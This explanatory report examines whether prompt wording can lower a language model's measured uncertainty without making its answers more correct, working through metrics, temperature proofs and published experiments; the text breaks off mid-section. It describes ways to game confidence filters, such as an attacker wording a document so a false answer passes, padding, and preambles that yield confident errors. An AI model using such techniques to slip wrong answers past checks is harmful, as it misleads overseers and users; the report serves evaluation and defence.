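# Can prompts lower a language model's measured uncertainty without making its answers more correct?

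## What uncertainty metrics measure, and what counts as correct

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers often use these probabilities to judge how far they can trust an answer. Others draw several answers to the same question and check how much they differ, or ask the model how sure it is. An uncertainty metric is any number produced by these methods that people interpret as how unsure the model is, with low uncertainty meaning high confidence.

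Suppose a developer asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney" with a probability of 0.60. The developer adds "You are an expert geographer" to the prompt, and the model again answers "Sydney", now with a probability of 0.90. The second prompt does better on the uncertainty metric, but both answers are wrong because the capital is Canberra. The question is whether prompts can also lower real models' measured uncertainty without making their answers more correct, and how anyone would notice.

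Small changes to a prompt can make a real model give a wrong answer with high confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then asked them again after a harmless preamble, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but after the child's preamble it named the author, J.K. Rowling, with a probability of 0.99. The researchers were searching for such failures, so this example doesn't show how common they are.

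### How a model assigns probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the process with the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities from the longer text.

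Underneath, the network produces a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary. A step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(t) = exp(z for token t) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Dividing the scores by a setting called temperature before this step makes the probabilities more even or more lopsided. Each is the probability that a particular token comes next, given all the text so far, including the developer's instructions, the question and whatever the model has already written. It is not the probability that the resulting sentence is true.

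### The metrics

**Log-probability** is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. Certainty gives 0, and anything less gives a negative number. Logarithms turn the multiplication of many small probabilities into addition. For an answer of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token after the prompt and the earlier tokens:

log p(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N

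If a model answers "Charles Darwin" and assigns a probability of 0.80 to "Charles" and 0.95 to "Darwin", the sum of the log probabilities is −0.22 − 0.05 = −0.27, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.76. All logarithms here and below are natural.

Long answers score worse on this sum just because they are long. The usual fix is to divide by N, which gives −0.14 here. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this has little theoretical justification. It amounts to assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length, which is roughly true for some tasks and false for others. Simhi and colleagues avoided the issue by using only the first token of the actual answer, because they noticed that later tokens often get high probabilities whether the answer is right or wrong.

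**Perplexity** is the same average with the sign reversed and the logarithm undone:

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N )

"Charles Darwin" has a perplexity of exp(0.14), about 1.15. The minimum is 1, and a perplexity of 4 means the text was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens at every step. Course notes from the University of Cambridge describe perplexity as a measure of overall confidence in a result, and many developers use it that way.

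The meaning of a low perplexity score depends on which text is scored. UK AISI's *Perplexity*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes one scorer for a whole input text and another for a target passage that follows a prompt. If the target is a reference answer known to be true, low perplexity means that the model assigns high probability to that answer. If the target is the model's own output, low perplexity means only that the wording was predictable to the model, and the output may still be wrong.

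**Token entropy** takes in the alternatives as well as the token that the model wrote. It is high when the probability is spread over many candidates and zero when one candidate has all of it:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t), summed over all possible next tokens

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, use the example "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates". If a model gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1, the entropy is 0.90. If it gave any one of the three words a probability of 0.9, the entropy would be about 0.4.

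**Predictive entropy** applies the same formula to whole answers:

PE = −Σ p(s) log p(s), summed over all possible answers s

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, so the predictive entropy is 0.94. In practice, researchers can't list every possible answer, so they estimate the entropy by sampling some answers and averaging their negative log-probabilities. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sampled ten answers per question.

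**Semantic entropy** is Kuhn and colleagues' answer to an obvious defect of predictive entropy. Put "It's Paris" in the place of "Rome" and the predictive entropy is still 0.94, although the model now wavers only between two ways of saying the same thing. So they first group answers that mean the same and add up the probabilities within each group c:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over all meanings c

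Paris now has probability 0.9 and London 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.33. A second, smaller model groups two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues checked this model against their own reading of 300 outputs and found that its accuracy was 92.7% on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

The name covers more than one calculation. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) weights each meaning by its probability, as in the formula above. Kuhn and colleagues print an estimator for sampled answers that gives every meaning equal weight, and Simhi and colleagues and Soudani and colleagues repeat it. For the Paris and London groups, this estimator gives 1.20, while the weighted version gives 0.33. A third version counts how many sampled answers share each meaning, so it needs no probabilities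 from the model. If four of five sampled answers agree and one differs, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50. Values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the formulas match.

**Stated confidence** is what the model reports when someone asks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked for a score from 0 to 10 along with each answer:

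stated confidence = reported score / 10

A reply of 8 thus counts as 0.8. The model generates this score like any other text, so it need not match the model's own probabilities. On classification tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared the score, question by question, with the probability of the option the model chose. The average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

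### What counts as correct

A correctness label records whether a particular answer is right. The simplest way to produce labels is exact match, which Soudani and colleagues used. It counts an answer as right only if it is identical, token by token, to a reference answer. This works for short factual questions, but imperfectly. For example, Scholastic published the American edition of the Harry Potter book and Bloomsbury published the British one, so if Scholastic were the only reference answer, exact match would mark "Bloomsbury" wrong.

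Exact match can mark many correct answers as errors. Simhi and colleagues found that it rejected synonyms and small variations, so they added filters, including one for synonyms and one for answers that shared most of their word stems with the reference. The filters removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors. They were deliberately strict and probably removed some real errors too. Still, a study of confident errors that doesn't use such filters may count a fair number of confident correct answers as errors.

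A human or another model can judge answers by their meaning instead of their spelling, but these judges also make mistakes. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compared their automatic labels with human ones and warned that fixed reference answers are a poor fit for open-ended conversation.

What counts as correct also depends on how refusals to answer are scored. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a model says "I don't know" to 100 questions, and a new prompt forbids that answer. If one in five of its guesses is right, the model gains 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones. The share of all questions answered correctly goes up, but whether the model has become "more correct" depends on how bad a wrong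 answer is compared with a refusal. A fair comparison of two prompts therefore has to count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

### Confidence, accuracy, calibration and discrimination

The average confidence of a set of answers requires no labels. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, requires nothing else.

Calibration relates the two. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, about 80% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

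ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is about order alone: do right answers get higher scores than wrong ones? The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. One can compute it by pairing every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + half of the ties) / all pairs

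A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

The table starts from a model that answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.8, and four of those are correct. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.4, and two are correct. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

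| Change | Right answers at each confidence | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 4 of 5 at 0.80; 2 of 5 at 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Same answers, every score 0.15 higher | 4 of 5 at 0.95; 2 of 5 at 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Same answers, every score 0.60 | 6 of 10 at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Same scores, two more answers wrong | 3 of 5 at 0.80; 1 of 5 at 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
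| One more answer right, lower scores raised to match | 4 of 5 at 0.80; 3 of 5 at 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.62 |

Raising every score by 0.15 is the Sydney case on a larger scale. It increases confidence without changing accuracy, and AUROC does not change because the order of the scores is the same. Giving every answer a score of 0.60 keeps calibration perfect but makes the score useless for picking out errors. In the last row, the model has improved and its higher confidence is justified, yet AUROC falls. A developer who sees only average confidence cannot tell that row from the one where every score rose by 0.15, and might even prefer the latter because its average is higher.

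Zhang and colleagues found a case where confidence changed but accuracy did not. When they removed the request for a confidence score from the prompt for base models (models without the later training to follow instructions), the average probability of the chosen option rose from 0.569 to 0.617. Accuracy, on a scale where guessing scores 0, stayed at 0.405, while ECE improved from 0.140 to 0.122. One simple explanation is that many of the probabilities had been too low. So lower uncertainty with unchanged accuracy is sometimes a correction, and ECE can improve without the answers getting better.

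Simhi and colleagues object that AUROC measures overall order and so overlooks wrong answers with high confidence. For each model, they set the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still scored above it. Pesaranghader and Li recommend ECE for this problem, since entropy stays low when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. ECE can show that a model is overconfident in general, but it needs labels. It also describes a whole set of answers, so it cannot identify which ones are wrong.

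### Why people use the metrics, and what gaming means

None of the six uncertainty metrics uses the correct answer in its formula. This makes them useful in practice, because a company can compute them on live traffic, even for questions nobody has answered, whereas accuracy, ECE and AUROC require labels. The model already computes log-probabilities when it generates text. Semantic entropy takes more compute because it requires extra answers, about ten per question in Farquhar and colleagues' tests.

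The metrics are also useful. Across 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy without the grouping by meaning, both well above chance. They make no claim about questions on which a model is consistently wrong, such as the J.K. Rowling question, where the answer's semantic entropy was practically zero.

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a developer guide that the company has since archived, gives a similar example. OpenAI gave a model a short article on Ada Lovelace and asked whether the article fully answers certain questions. For two questions that the article only partly covers, the model answered "False" to one with 99.14% probability and "True" to the other with 99.59%. OpenAI concludes that the probability measures the model's certainty in its classification, not whether the classification is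 correct. The guide also says that perplexity can be used to compare the confidence of results from different prompts.

Gaming an uncertainty metric means lowering measured uncertainty without a matching gain in correctness, whether or not anyone intends to. An attacker games the metric by wording a document so that a false answer gets past a confidence filter. A well-meaning developer also games it by trying twenty prompts and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity without checking the answers, if that prompt doesn't get more of them right.

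## Why uncertainty can fall while the answers stay the same

Small made-up examples, which a reader can check with a calculator, show how an uncertainty metric can improve while the answers stay the same.

### Temperature

Logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose a question has three possible answers and the model gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The entropy is 0.83 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms).

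At temperature 0.5 the logits become 4, 2 and 0. The top probability rises to 0.867 and the entropy drops to 0.44. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy cannot change if the software always picks the top answer.

This works for any logits. Dividing the softmax formula through by its largest term gives:

top probability = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(−gap / T) over the other answers)

Here T is the temperature, and each gap is the highest logit minus an answer's logit. Gaps are never negative, so lowering T makes each exponential smaller, or leaves it at 1 if the gap is zero. The top probability therefore cannot fall.

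Entropy falls too. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a short proof. Write β for 1/T and Z for the sum of exp(βz) over all answers. The entropy is then log Z − β × (mean of z), where the mean weights each logit by its probability. When β changes, log Z changes at a rate equal to the mean of z, and the mean itself changes at a rate equal to the variance of z. Two terms cancel, which leaves:

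dH/dβ = −β × (variance of z)

A variance is never negative, so entropy can only fall or stay level as the temperature goes down. The proof doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

If the software samples an answer instead of picking the top one, lowering the temperature does change accuracy, but you can't tell from the entropy whether accuracy rises or falls. Halving the temperature lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 regardless of which answer is right. The chance of a right answer rises from 0.665 to 0.867 if the top answer is right, but falls from 0.245 to 0.117 if the second answer is right.

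A prompt can have the same effect as lowering the temperature. If an extra sentence in the prompt changed the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0), the probabilities would be exactly those that the original logits give at temperature 0.5. Mathematically, a prompt could widen the gaps between the logits even on questions where the top answer is wrong.

The proof covers a single choice among fixed options. In practice, software applies the temperature to each token separately, and Mattei and Loureiro show that the entropy of a whole text can rise as the temperature falls. In their toy model, the first of two tokens is a 51–49 choice. The slightly more likely token leads to another 51–49 choice, while the other leads to a second token that is 99% certain. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the model take the more uncertain path more often, which raises the entropy of the two-token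 text from 1.05 to 1.08. Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether this matters for real language models.

### Averaging over tokens

Suppose a model answers a question with one token, to which it assigns a probability of 0.4. The perplexity is 1/0.4, or 2.5. A new prompt then leads the model to give the same answer in a complete sentence, which adds nine boilerplate tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. The average negative log-probability is now (0.916 + 9 × 0.010) / 10, or 0.101, and the perplexity falls to about 1.11.

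With m boilerplate tokens of probability q around an answer token of probability a, the formula is:

perplexity = exp( (−log a − m log q) / (m + 1) )

As m grows, a matters less and the perplexity approaches 1/q. With 99 boilerplate tokens, the perplexity is 1.02. Even nine are enough to mislead someone who compares prompts by perplexity, because the padded answer with a probability of 0.4 has a perplexity of 1.106, which looks slightly better than the 1.111 of a bare answer with a probability of 0.9.

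The total log-probability moves in the opposite direction, falling from −0.92 to −1.01. The padded text therefore looks more certain by the average and less certain by the total, although the answer hasn't changed.

*U-Space* (2026) tested this on real models by keeping a question, such as "What color is snow?", and its answer fixed while adding more and more filler reasoning between them, up to 20,000 tokens. At each length, it checked that the answer was still the model's top choice. As the filler grew, uncertainty scores that average over tokens moved toward the filler's own score. Measured uncertainty therefore falls when the filler is easier to predict than the answer and rises when it is harder.

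Much of the text around an answer is easy to predict. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports high probabilities for stock openings such as "To solve this problem" and for tokens late in a text. After the twentieth token, the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens.

Uncertainty can also fall within an answer because its early words make the later ones easy to predict. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) examined the probabilities that Llama-3-8B, a small open model, assigned to the wrong answer "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" when the question asked for an explanation of Obama. The probabilities were near zero for "Harry Potter", which has nothing to do with the question, but close to the maximum from "Philosopher" onward, because the start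 of the title makes the rest predictable. Seo and colleagues observed that mean confidence tends to rise with the length of the name, whether or not the answer makes sense.

They don't quantify this tendency, and long names may differ from short ones in other ways. But they also found that the correlation between mean confidence and correctness tends to weaken as the average includes more tokens, as we would expect from the arithmetic.

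Scoring only the first token avoids the dilution, but that token can be easy to predict even for a model that knows nothing about the subject. When Seo and colleagues asked for an explanation of *Breaking Dawn*, a novel in the *Twilight* series, the model tended to begin by repeating the title.

Researchers still use scores that cover everything a model writes. The entropy score in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), for example, includes reasoning and formatting tokens. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes TokenSAR, an alternative to dividing by length that gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning. If such a method gave the nine boilerplate tokens no weight, the perplexity in the example would return to 2.5.

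### Concentration on one wrong answer

A prompt can also reduce uncertainty by removing some of the wrong answers. Suppose a model that is asked for the capital of Australia spreads its probability over four cities. The developer then adds a remark about a holiday photo of the Opera House, and two of the wrong cities drop out:

| | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Canberra (correct) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
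| Original prompt | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.38 |
| With the added remark | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With both prompts, the model's top answer is Sydney and the chance of sampling the correct answer, Canberra, is 0.20. Accuracy is therefore the same whether the software takes the top answer or samples one, but the top probability rises from 0.30 to 0.80. Semantic entropy falls by the same amount as ordinary entropy, because the four cities are four different meanings.

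Splitting the entropy into two parts shows what happened. Let c be the probability of the correct answer and H_wrong the entropy among the wrong answers alone:

H = [−c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c)] + (1 − c) × H_wrong

With the original prompt, the entropy is 0.500 + 0.80 × 1.095, or 1.38. The added remark reduces H_wrong to zero without changing c, so the entropy falls to 0.500. The term in square brackets is also ambiguous, because it has the same value for c = 0.20 as for c = 0.80. If the remark had also lowered the probability of Canberra to 0.05, the entropy would have fallen further, to 0.20, even though the model would have been less likely to answer correctly.

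Real models can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and separated out the cases where all 15 repeated the same error. They then measured how well semantic entropy distinguished errors from correct answers in four open models. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied from sample to sample, but fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, around or below chance, for errors that all 15 samples repeated.

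Semantic entropy did poorly on unanimous errors partly because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of disagreement. But token probabilities, which they did not use in the selection, also did worse, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63 on unanimous errors against 0.65 to 0.86 on the others. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many unanimous ones, or slightly more. If that also holds for newer models, a growing share of the remaining errors will look certain. Tan and colleagues do not show that prompts cause unanimous errors, but Simhi and colleagues showed, using a school-project preamble, that a prompt can produce at least some of them.

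Uncertainty can also look low when a question has more than one reading. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), models can pick one interpretation arbitrarily and stick to it, so their samples agree. In tests of Gemma-3-12b, another open model, ambiguous questions got lower uncertainty scores than questions the model answered wrongly. Conversely, when a question had several correct answers, uncertainty was higher even though the model was right.

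### Same probabilities, different truths

No formula that uses only the model's output probabilities can avoid all these problems, as a simple argument shows.

Suppose a country replaces its prime minister overnight, and a developer asks a model who the prime minister is, once the day before and once the day after. The model and prompt are the same both times, so the probabilities are too. Any score computed from those probabilities is therefore also the same, even though the model's answer is right on the first day and wrong on the second.

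Let P₁ and P₂ be the probability distributions over everything the model could write in two cases, and let S be any function of such a distribution. If P₁ = P₂, then S(P₁) = S(P₂), even if the answer is right in one case and wrong in the other. This applies to log-probability, perplexity and every kind of entropy. It also applies to stated confidence, since the model generates that from the same distribution. Sampling adds random variation, but that variation is unrelated to whether the answer is right. If every right answer in a test set were paired with a wrong answer from an identical distribution, any such score would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

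*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods measure how consistent a model's answers are with one another, not whether they are correct, and calls them "fundamentally blind to factual reality". This is a fair description of the formulas, but it understates how useful they are, because right and wrong answers often have different probabilities, as the results of Farquhar and colleagues show. The argument proves that some pairs of cases are impossible to tell apart, but it doesn't establish how many.

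Getting past the limit requires information from outside the model's own probabilities, which can come from a second model or from correctness labels. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave a unanimous wrong answer. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the set of all true statements as an unknown language that a detector has to learn. In this setting, a detector that sees only true statements typically cannot learn to recognise false ones, but one that also sees false statements labelled as false can. Unlike the prime minister argument, this result concerns what a detector can learn from examples, but both imply that outside evidence about errors is necessary.

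### What survives a change in confidence

A change that raises confidence may leave the ranking of answers intact, and for some purposes only the ranking matters. If a company sends the least confident 10% of answers to a human, it will send the same answers whether the scores run from 0.4 to 0.8 or from 0.7 to 0.95, as long as the order is the same. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make this point about calibration methods that adjust scores without reordering them, which leave the set of accepted answers unchanged. But if the software uses a fixed cutoff of 0.8, it would flag the answer with logits (2, 1, 0) at temperature 1 and accept it at temperature 0.5.

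Changing the temperature never changes the top answer to a question. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other kind of adjustment that is linear in the logits guarantees this. Whether changing the temperature also preserves the order of confidence across questions depends on the number of answer options.

With two options there is only one gap, so the top probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T)). A larger gap gives higher confidence at every temperature, so changing the temperature doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) relies on this when it scores models on two-option questions.

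With three options the order can change:

| Logits | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.9, −10) | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.576 | 0.379 |

The first question has one very close rival answer and one very unlikely one, while the second has two rivals at a moderate distance. At temperature 1, the first question has the lower confidence because its close rival takes more probability than the second question's two rivals combined. At temperature 5, the second question's gaps of 1 shrink to 0.2, and its two rivals together take enough probability to give it the lower confidence. The order changes at a temperature of about 1.3.

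Suppose the model is right on the first question and wrong on the second. Lowering the temperature from 5 to 1 makes it more confident in both answers, but also gives the wrong answer the higher confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four options, in which temperatures of 0.3, 1 and 3 produce three different orders. Scores computed without softmax do not have this problem. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that temperature does not change the ranking by highest logit or by the gap between the top two logits.

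Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because they require a precise pattern of logits. They seem to overlook that two questions that change places at one exact temperature then stay swapped, as the pair in the table does at every temperature above 1.3. Their experiments are better evidence that swaps are rare. On a standard set of images, fitting a temperature improved ECE for three image classifiers and left ranking quality largely unchanged.

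A temperature divides all logits on all questions by the same number, while a prompt can change each logit on each question by a different amount. A prompt can therefore raise confidence a lot on one question and only a little on the next, and it can change the top answer. This makes temperature a best case for preserving how questions rank by uncertainty, and even temperature can sometimes change that ranking.

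### When lower uncertainty is informative

Lower uncertainty is evidence of better answers when confidence tracks correctness on the inputs in question. Within one prompt, this means more confident answers are more often right. Rabanser and Papernot use the term "ranking error" for departures from this ordering.

Confidence scores can rank answers well under each of two prompts and still not show which prompt gives more accurate answers. In the earlier example, every score rose by 0.15, but the ranking and the accuracy stayed the same. To compare the prompts, a given confidence score must correspond to the same accuracy under both. Calibration under both prompts is enough, because accuracy then equals average confidence, so a rise of 0.1 in average confidence would mean a rise of 0.1 in accuracy. The base models that Zhang and colleagues tested cannot have been calibrated under both of their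 prompts, because average confidence rose while accuracy did not change.

The condition can also hold for some inputs and fail for others. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that current uncertainty estimates work well on unambiguous questions but perform nearly at random on ambiguous ones. This is likely because spreading probability over several answers indicates ignorance when only one is right, but may reflect knowledge when several are. Similarly, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, point out that a calibration temperature fitted to one dataset often does not suit another.

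Even labels from the right kind of input can be misleading if there are too few of them. Developers often choose the temperature that makes the correct labels most probable. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model gets every labelled question right, this method pushes the temperature toward zero and the confidence toward 1. A model could get twenty easy questions right by luck, and it would then also assign confidence near 1 to its later mistakes.

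Under the same equations, a prompt could also lower the entropy and correct the answer by moving probability from Sydney to Canberra. Only experiments on real prompts can show whether this is more common than lowering the entropy while leaving the answer wrong.

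## Experiments on prompt wording and output format

An experiment can show whether a prompt lowers measured uncertainty without improving correctness only if it changes the prompt, keeps the same test questions, and records both confidence and correctness. Many experiments record only confidence or only correctness. Others report accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) but not average confidence, so readers can see how closely confidence matches accuracy but often can't tell whether confidence rose or fell.

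### Dropping the request for a confidence score

Zhang and colleagues recorded all three on eight classification tasks. The whole study included 30 open models. They gave the base models three versions of the prompt. The first explained at length what a confidence score means and how to format the answer. The second only added a short question about the answer and its score after each item, and the third didn't mention confidence. Every version included two worked examples, and in the first two versions these also showed confidence scores.

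| Models and prompt | Average probability of the chosen option | Accuracy (guessing = 0) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, long explanation and request | 0.569 | 0.405 | 0.140 |
| Base, short request | 0.596 | 0.413 | 0.129 |
| Base, no request | 0.617 | 0.405 | 0.122 |
| Instruction-tuned, with request | 0.875 | 0.367 | 0.286 |
| Instruction-tuned, no request | 0.881 | 0.370 | 0.294 |

Comparing the first and third prompts gives the result mentioned earlier, that a prompt can lower measured uncertainty without making a model's answers more correct on average. The request for a score may not be the only cause, because the explanation and the formatting rules were removed with it. Comparing the second and third prompts is cleaner, since they differ only in the request and the example scores. In that comparison, the probability still rose significantly, by 0.021, and the small drop in accuracy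 was well within what chance could produce.

The lower ECE suggests that the extra confidence corrected underconfidence. Even so, it would be wrong to choose the third prompt on the assumption that higher probabilities mean better answers.

For the instruction-tuned models, no difference was statistically significant. Dropping a confidence request is therefore not a general way to raise token probabilities, and the result for base models may not apply to the chat models most people use. But the instruction-tuned models had little room to rise from 0.875. They were also badly calibrated with either prompt, with an ECE at least twice that of the base models.

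Comparing average accuracy can miss changes in individual answers. If the new prompt corrected ten answers and made ten others wrong, the average would be the same.

### Stated confidence and token probability can part ways

Zhang and colleagues also put short remarks before the task, such as "Your last answer was perfect." Across three models and eight tasks, approving remarks raised average stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 out of 10. The correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities fell from 0.266 to 0.130.

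Criticism had a similar effect. Models reported an average confidence of 8.61 after reading remarks such as one saying their last answer was full of mistakes, and 8.65 after reading nonsense about square circles and triangles. The correlation fell in both cases. Instructing models to make the reported score reflect their own probabilities did not significantly change the average confidence or the correlation.

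The results for these remarks don't include accuracy, so they can't show whether the answers got better or worse. They do show why stated confidence and token probability should be reported separately. After the praise, the stated scores rose but became a poorer guide to the token probabilities. A reader given only the stated scores, labelled "confidence", might have assumed that the token probabilities had risen too.

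Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, changed token probabilities while stated confidence stayed fixed. They collected answers to four sets of questions from five open instruction-tuned models, with a stated confidence and a correctness label for each answer. They then measured the token probabilities of the same answers after different prompts. Their token score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity.

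The average token score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question. It was 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Accuracy could not change because the answers and labels were the same for both prompts.

With the longer prompt, AUROC also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the scores were not only higher but also much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Average ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, but scores that are much too low can produce the same ECE as scores that are much too high. The average score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the longer prompt.

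Most of the improvement in ranking came from an instruction to give only a short guess. Adding it to the question raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.721, while moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the reply made little difference. The instruction plausibly helped because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so without it the model gives a name on its own a low probability, whether or not the name is right.

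This tested the measurement rather than how the two prompts would compare in everyday use, where a model might write a different answer after the bare question. The result still matters to anyone who sets a confidence threshold, because a cutoff of 0.5 would be far above the average score with one prompt and well below it with the other.

Stated confidence also depended on how the answer was written. When Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer, stated confidence was 0.114 higher for its standard form than for an accepted alternative. That is about twice the difference between correct and plausible wrong answers, where confidence was 0.056 higher for the correct ones.

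A third way to measure confidence is to ask a model to reconsider and see whether it keeps its answer. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, did this with 187 questions about causes. Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model, kept only 13% of its answers after the prompt "Please think again carefully." It kept 98% when the researchers first asked for a confidence score and then explained that they always ask for a double check. About 68% of its first answers were right, and the model appeared either very unsure or very sure of similar answers depending on the follow-up.

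### Expressions of certainty in the prompt

An early experiment found that confident wording in a prompt could make answers less accurate. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 phrases to trivia questions and had the model complete lines such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's…". GPT-3's accuracy averaged 47% after phrases that expressed doubt and 40% after phrases that expressed certainty. On one set of questions, accuracy was 42% with "I'm certain it's" and 56% with "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

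Zhou and colleagues also computed the entropy of the model's candidates, leaving out the top one. On all four question sets, this entropy was slightly lower after expressions of certainty, for example 2.92 against 2.98 on the trivia set TriviaQA, even though those prompts led to less accurate answers. But this entropy can't show whether total uncertainty fell, because it omits the top candidate, which usually matters most.

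The proposed explanation is that models imitate how people write. In a collection of posts from question-and-answer websites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions but 104 times in answers. People often sound certain when asking for help ("I'm sure it's a simple error").

The effect was smaller in GPT-4, the newest model Zhou and colleagues tested, which scored 82.2% after hedges and 79.3% after emphatic phrases. Its log-probabilities were unavailable, so there is no matching measure of its uncertainty. The later results from Zhang and colleagues show that remarks about a model's past performance change the confidence it reports. They neither confirm nor contradict the loss of accuracy that Zhou and colleagues found.

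### Telling a model that it has insight into its own uncertainty

Some developers try to improve confidence reports with a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to the whole conversation. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, wrote system prompts that encourage a model to reflect on its own confidence and put it into words. They judged the results by faithfulness:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − consistency|

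Decisiveness is a score from 0 to 1 for how firmly the model words a claim. Consistency is the share of 20 extra sampled answers that support the claim, counting unclear cases as half. The prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

Faithfulness doesn't measure correctness, so a model that repeats the same wrong answer in all 20 samples and states it without hedging gets a perfect score of 1. In tests with simpler prompts, the correlation between faithfulness and accuracy across sets of questions ranged from −0.61 for one model to 0.52 for another. A prompt that makes a model more faithful may therefore not make its answers more correct.

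Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested a prompt that told four models they were good at sensing their own uncertainty and had privileged access to internal signals of it. For each hedging phrase, such as "I think", Liu and Cohan calculated the average consistency of the sentences that contained it. If the phrases carry distinct meanings, these averages should differ.

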